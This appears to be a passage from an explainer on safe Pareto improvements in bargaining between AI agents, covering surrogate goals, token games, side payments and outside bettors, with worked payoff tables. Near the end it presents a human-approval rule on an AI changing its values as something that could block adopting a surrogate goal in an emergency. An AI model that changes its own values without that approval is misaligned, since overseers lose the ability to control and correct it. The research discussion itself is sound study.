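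The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda treats this as an open problem. An agent will want to join a safe Pareto improvement only if joining doesn't lead its partner to demand more, and the agenda suggests two ways to make this requirement precise. *Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands whether or not its partner joins. *Foreknowledge independence* means that it makes the same demands whatever it believes about whether its partner will join. The simple renegotiation programs satisfy the first condition, because their defaults don't change when the partner renegotiates. Player 1 in the example fails the second, because it chose a rigid default only in the expectation of a fallback. The agenda doesn't settle whether partners would insist on the second condition.

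Whether an agent bargains as carefully over a surrogate goal as over its original one may depend on when it adopts the surrogate. If the threatened vendor comes to care about its flag before deciding how firmly to bargain, it will be as careful with the flag as it would have been with its stock. If it decides how firmly to bargain first, knowing that only the flag will be at risk, it has little reason to be careful. Agents therefore have a reason to adopt surrogate goals before making any other bargaining commitments.

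### A flaw in the no-punishment assumption

The researcher Lukas Finnveden raised a different problem, with the sets rather than the defaults. Suppose player 2 would accept (3, 1) as a last resort because it would otherwise get 0. If player 1's program offers (1, 1) to any partner it would otherwise fail to reach agreement with, player 2 can refuse (3, 1) and still get 1. Player 2 loses nothing by refusing, and it may gain if player 1 would accept something better for player 2. But player 1 gets 1 instead of 3, so extending its set makes it worse off.

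Theorem 3 assumes that player 2 wouldn't respond this way, since it would have no reason to. Finnveden's objection undermines that justification, so although the proof is still valid, its assumption now looks much less mild. The researchers accepted the objection and proposed that player 1 add the fallback only if player 2 hasn't narrowed its set in response. This seems promising because player 2 would again have something to lose by refusing (3, 1), but they haven't yet formally confirmed that it works.

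Agents may also judge each other by rough signs instead of reading each other's programs in full. An agent that refuses all safe Pareto improvements might then bargain harder against any agent that looks willing to use them, which would again violate the assumption. The theorem also has both players submit their programs at the same time. If one moves first, its willingness to renegotiate may reveal something about its position, and DiGiovanni and colleagues leave that case open.

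### Promises that anyone can check afterwards

Agents are tempted to demand more when a clash becomes less bad relative to the other outcomes. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this with *token games*, which change all the payoffs in proportion. The players first promise to carry out a particular lottery over real actions for each combination of moves, then write down moves that have no effect in themselves. Observers can check afterwards whether the players kept their promises, for example if the lotteries use public random numbers, so nobody has to inspect a commission's reasoning or a robot's instructions.

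In one example, two countries dispute part of a newly ice-free seaway. Each can claim that part by sending its navy or making an announcement.

| Choices | Default payoffs | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Country 1 sends its navy, country 2 announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Country 1 announces, country 2 sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

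Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. (The published table has −5.5 in the last row, which doesn't fit this formula.) This change doesn't affect whether a country prefers to risk sending its navy, so making a clash less harmful gives neither country a reason to be bolder.

The extra value comes from actions that the countries would normally avoid. Each could claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but by default it does better by claiming only the disputed part. If both claim everything and only country 1 sends its navy, they get (8, −1). A lottery with a two-thirds chance of this outcome and a one-third chance of the reverse gives (5, 2) on average. For the last row, they can toss a coin between war and joint control. War remains possible in the token game because a clash must still be bad enough to deter the countries as much as before.

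Many games have no such improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a two-player game has none if two different outcomes that the players might reach by default are already on the frontier. Neither outcome can change without hurting a player, and a conversion of the form *au* + *b* that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged. The Scheduling Game therefore has no such improvement, since (3, 1) and (1, 3) are both on its frontier.

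If the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can improve any inefficient outcome and leave efficient ones unchanged. That would help in the Scheduling Game, but it brings back the temptation to make aggressive demands.

### Payments and outside bettors

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for ways around this limit, such as letting the players pay each other. In a version of Chicken, the payoffs are (−9, −9) if both dare, (6, 1) or (1, 5) if only one does, and (3, 3) if both swerve. With payments, player 1's payoffs can become 0.8 times their old value plus 1.2, while player 2's stay the same. If both dare, they then get (−6, −9) instead of (−9, −9), and (1, 5) becomes (2, 5). Only player 1 gains, but nobody loses and neither player's incentives change.

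Letting players destroy, or "burn", some of their own payoff also makes new improvements possible, because a player may need to burn part of its gain to keep its payoffs in proportion while the other player's rise. In two-player games that have no improvement without burning, burning can help only one of the players.

The most ambitious scheme brings in an outsider. Suppose the payoffs in Chicken are the same except that a player who dares alone gets 5 and the other gets 1. Every outcome but the crash now has a total of 6, and payments between the players can't help. Instead, they sell the outsider a contract that pays 24 if both dare in the token game. If both do, they play an outcome with a total of 6 instead of crashing, pay the outsider 24 and divide the loss so that each ends up with −9. Daring is as dangerous for the players as before, but their loss goes to the outsider instead of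 being destroyed.

If each player dares one time in six, as in the equilibrium where both randomise, the contract is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit. The players split the price, so each gains a third of a unit whatever happens. Their expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6, the most the game allows. If the two people in the Scheduling Game could pay in money, the same scheme could work there, using a contract that pays $4 after a missed meeting in the token game.

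Like Charlie, who received what Alice and Bob couldn't agree on, the outsider profits when the players clash and so has a reason to encourage conflict. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the outsider can't influence the game, that the players make no other commitments before the sale, and that the price stays hidden until they have played. These conditions are easier to meet in a single well-supervised negotiation than between agents that deal with each other regularly.

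They also tested several methods, though not the outside bettors, on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. Token games with payments found larger improvements than earlier methods, and found them much more often. But payments also tended to make it harder to choose among the improvements, because they let the players shift gains from one to the other, which can give them more to disagree about.

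### Keeping the option open

One reader of the April agenda asked why capable AI systems wouldn't work this out for themselves. The reply was that they probably would, but they or their developers might first make a commitment that rules it out. For example, a developer might forbid a system to change its values without human approval, which would prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human was available to approve it.

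The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports initial tests of whether current AI models are willing to make such commitments. It also describes a benchmark, still in progress, that measures how well models reason about safe Pareto improvements, and says a shortage of researchers is holding the work back.
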